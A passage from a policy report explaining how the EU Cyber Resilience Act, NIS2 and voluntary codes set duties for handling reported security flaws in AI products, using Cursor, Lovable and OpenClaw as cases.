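Regulation 2025/327 on health data also amended the Act. A larger package of changes to EU digital law is under negotiation, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their position on simpler rules for data, privacy and cyber reporting. The title of an April draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), lists NIS2, the EU's main law on the security of important services, among the laws to be amended, but not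 the Cyber Resilience Act. The package will therefore probably leave the duties to finders unchanged.

### An installed code editor: Cursor

The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Jones Day (2026) describes more than 80 pages of non-binding explanation, examples and flowcharts that regulators are expected to consult. According to Noerr, the guidance covers how the Act treats software as a service and open-source software. These are the two difficult questions for AI products, as a comparison of Cursor, Lovable and OpenClaw shows.

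| Product | Likely position under the Act | Duties towards finders | Reports of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, an installed editor | Covered | All of them, from December 2027 | Compulsory since September 2026 |
| Lovable, a hosted service | Mostly outside | None under the Act | None under the Act; NIS2 may require incident reports |
| OpenClaw, an open-source project | Outside, with lighter rules for a supporting foundation | A documented security policy, from December 2027 | The foundation's duty starts in December 2027 |

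Cursor is the simplest case of the three, because users install it on computers that connect to the internet. The servers behind its AI features also count as part of the product if Cursor developed them and the editor needs them for one of its functions.

As Jones Day points out, products on sale before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the full requirements unless the vendor substantially modifies them afterwards, but the reporting duty already applies to them. An update counts as a substantial modification if, for example, it adds functions that raise the security risk and that the vendor did not foresee in its original risk assessment. AI editors often gain such functions, so the exemption is unlikely to help Cursor for long.

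Cursor ruled the flaw in Mindgard's report outside its bounty's scope, but under the Act that would not have removed the duty to repair it. The Act also requires products to be secure by default. Cursor told customers worried about hostile projects that they could turn on Workspace Trust, which would be a weak defence because the requirement covers the product's default settings. Cursor could still argue that the practical risk was low and that a slower repair was therefore reasonable, but this would be difficult to argue for a flaw rated high in severity and left open for months.

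The Act is less clear about the language model inside such a product. A vendor that discovers a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maker and share any fix it has developed. A model that runs on the user's computer as part of the product would probably count as a component. But the recitals exclude cloud services developed outside the vendor's responsibility, which seems to describe a model rented from another company. A small vendor might then have no clear duty to forward a report about the rented model, although Piao and colleagues recommend doing so. The vendor would still have to make its own product safe, for instance by having the assistant ask users before it sends anything out.

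### A hosted service: Lovable and NIS2

Customers use Lovable through a website. The Act covers a website or cloud service only if it supports a product such as an installed app. If Lovable offers a mobile app that depends on its servers, those servers count as part of the app. Otherwise, the Act probably does not cover the platform or the permissions fault that exposed customers' chats for 76 days in 2026.

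The Act may impose stricter duties on Lovable's customers than on Lovable. Someone who uses Lovable to build an installable app and sells it under their own name appears to be its manufacturer. They would need a contact address, a disclosure policy and the ability to fix flaws in code they may be unable to read. The Act usually wouldn't cover a customer who only publishes a website.

Before the Commission issued its guidance, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked it to explicitly exclude general-purpose cloud services not designed for a particular vendor's product. It argued in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that NIS2 typically covers these services.

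NIS2, or Directive (EU) 2022/2555, covers the security of organisations rather than products. EU countries apply it through their own laws. Companies it covers must manage security risks, which includes handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. They must also report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Regulators can fine companies that don't comply. A reported flaw that nobody has exploited is not normally an incident, so NIS2 also sets no deadline for replying to the person who found it.

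Its most useful contribution for finders may be the national coordinators. Each EU country has to name a CSIRT that can act as a go-between for finders and vendors, much as CERT/CC does. A finder who gets no answer from a European start-up can therefore ask a CSIRT for help without waiting for December 2027.

DIGITALEUROPE's argument is weaker for small companies. NIS2 generally applies to cloud providers that are at least medium-sized, which in practice means at least 50 staff, or both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. Lovable is presumably large enough. If the thirty-person start-up in the invented case moved its assistant to a website, it could fall outside both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. In that case, neither law would require it to publish an address for reporting flaws, though EU data protection law would still apply to any personal data it leaked.

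### An open-source project: OpenClaw

The Act covers open-source software only when someone supplies it as part of a business. Donations or help from companies do not by themselves bring free software under the Act if its makers do not monetise it. OpenClaw can therefore accept staff from Tencent and computing power from OpenAI without legally becoming a vendor. Charging for the software, or using it as a platform to sell other services, could bring it under the Act.

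The foundation that is taking over OpenClaw could become an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must document a security policy that encourages developers to handle flaws effectively, and must cooperate with regulators. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. Stewards cannot be fined for breaching the Act. Volunteers who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under it.

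Some official pages could lead a steward to think its reporting duty has already begun. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) mentions stewards directly after the duties that manufacturers have from September 2026. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* adds "once applicable" for stewards. This fits the Act better, because the article containing stewards' duties applies from December 2027.

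Companies that sell products containing OpenClaw will have the full duties of a manufacturer for the whole product, and will have to report flaws in OpenClaw's code to its maintainers. These reports could add to the maintainers' workload, but they should be more useful than most because a company that has written a fix must share it.

### Voluntary codes and American rules

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It calls on developers and operators of AI systems to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code and later a European standard, EN 304 223. The code and the standard apply to AI systems whether customers install them or use them online, so Lovable could follow them even though the Cyber Resilience Act mostly does not apply to it.

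Neither document sets a time limit for answering finders, and a company can ignore both without breaking the law. The standard may have more practical effect than the code, because a customer can write it into a contract and ask an auditor to check that the company follows it. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act only if the EU has listed it in its Official Journal for that purpose.

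CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, also from January 2025, explains how AI companies and the organisations that use their products can share information about attacks and flaws with the US government and with one another. A company that learns of a new prompt injection could use the playbook to warn others. Participation is voluntary, and someone who reports a flaw gets no right to an answer from the company.

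| Instrument | What it asks for | Who it applies to | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A contact address, a disclosure policy and prompt repair; reports of attacks within 24 hours | Vendors of software and devices sold in the EU | Regulators; fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| NIS2 | Vulnerability handling as part of wider security measures; incident reports | Mostly medium-sized and large providers of listed services | National regulators; fines |
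| UK code | A published disclosure policy | AI developers and operators that choose to follow it | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A published disclosure policy | The same, plus companies bound by a contract | Only through contracts and audits |
| CISA's playbook | Sharing information about attacks and flaws | Companies that choose to take part | None |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Developers of the most powerful models | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

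SB 53, one of the state AI laws that Disclose.io examined, requires reports of grave events, such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. The law could apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, but an ordinary leak from a coding assistant would not qualify, and developers are not required to answer people who report flaws. In 2020, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies for their own systems, but the order did not bind the companies that sell them software.

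### Whether small companies are ready

ENISA surveyed small and medium-sized firms in February and March 2026 and received responses from 194 organisations in 31 countries. It published the results in June as the *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026). Of the respondents, 66 per cent were aware of the Act, but many knew little about what it would require in practice, according to CADE's *ENISA launches cybersecurity maturity model to help SMEs prepare*. Medium-sized companies generally reported stronger security than smaller ones. The EU Retail Platform's *ENISA SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) describes awareness as widespread but reports that few firms had turned it into practical readiness.

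These figures may overstate how prepared small firms are, because a company that has never heard of the Act is less likely to fill in a survey about it. They also cover small firms in general, not AI companies specifically, and date from six months before the reporting duty began, so some firms will have prepared since.

ENISA has also released a self-assessment tool that rates a company's security as basic, intermediate or advanced in five areas, including vulnerability handling. A start-up using the tool could discover that nobody is responsible for its security mailbox. ENISA warns that even an advanced rating does not prove compliance.

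The best evidence specific to AI is still Piao and colleagues' count of vendors without a reporting channel. Those that sell installed software in the EU will have to create one by December 2027, and judging by Germany's largest listed companies, this can happen quickly.

Official figures on the reporting of attacks will take longer. ENISA has until September 2028 to produce its first report on trends in the notifications it receives. The Commission has the same deadline for assessing how well the platform works, and its first full review of the Act is due in December 2030.
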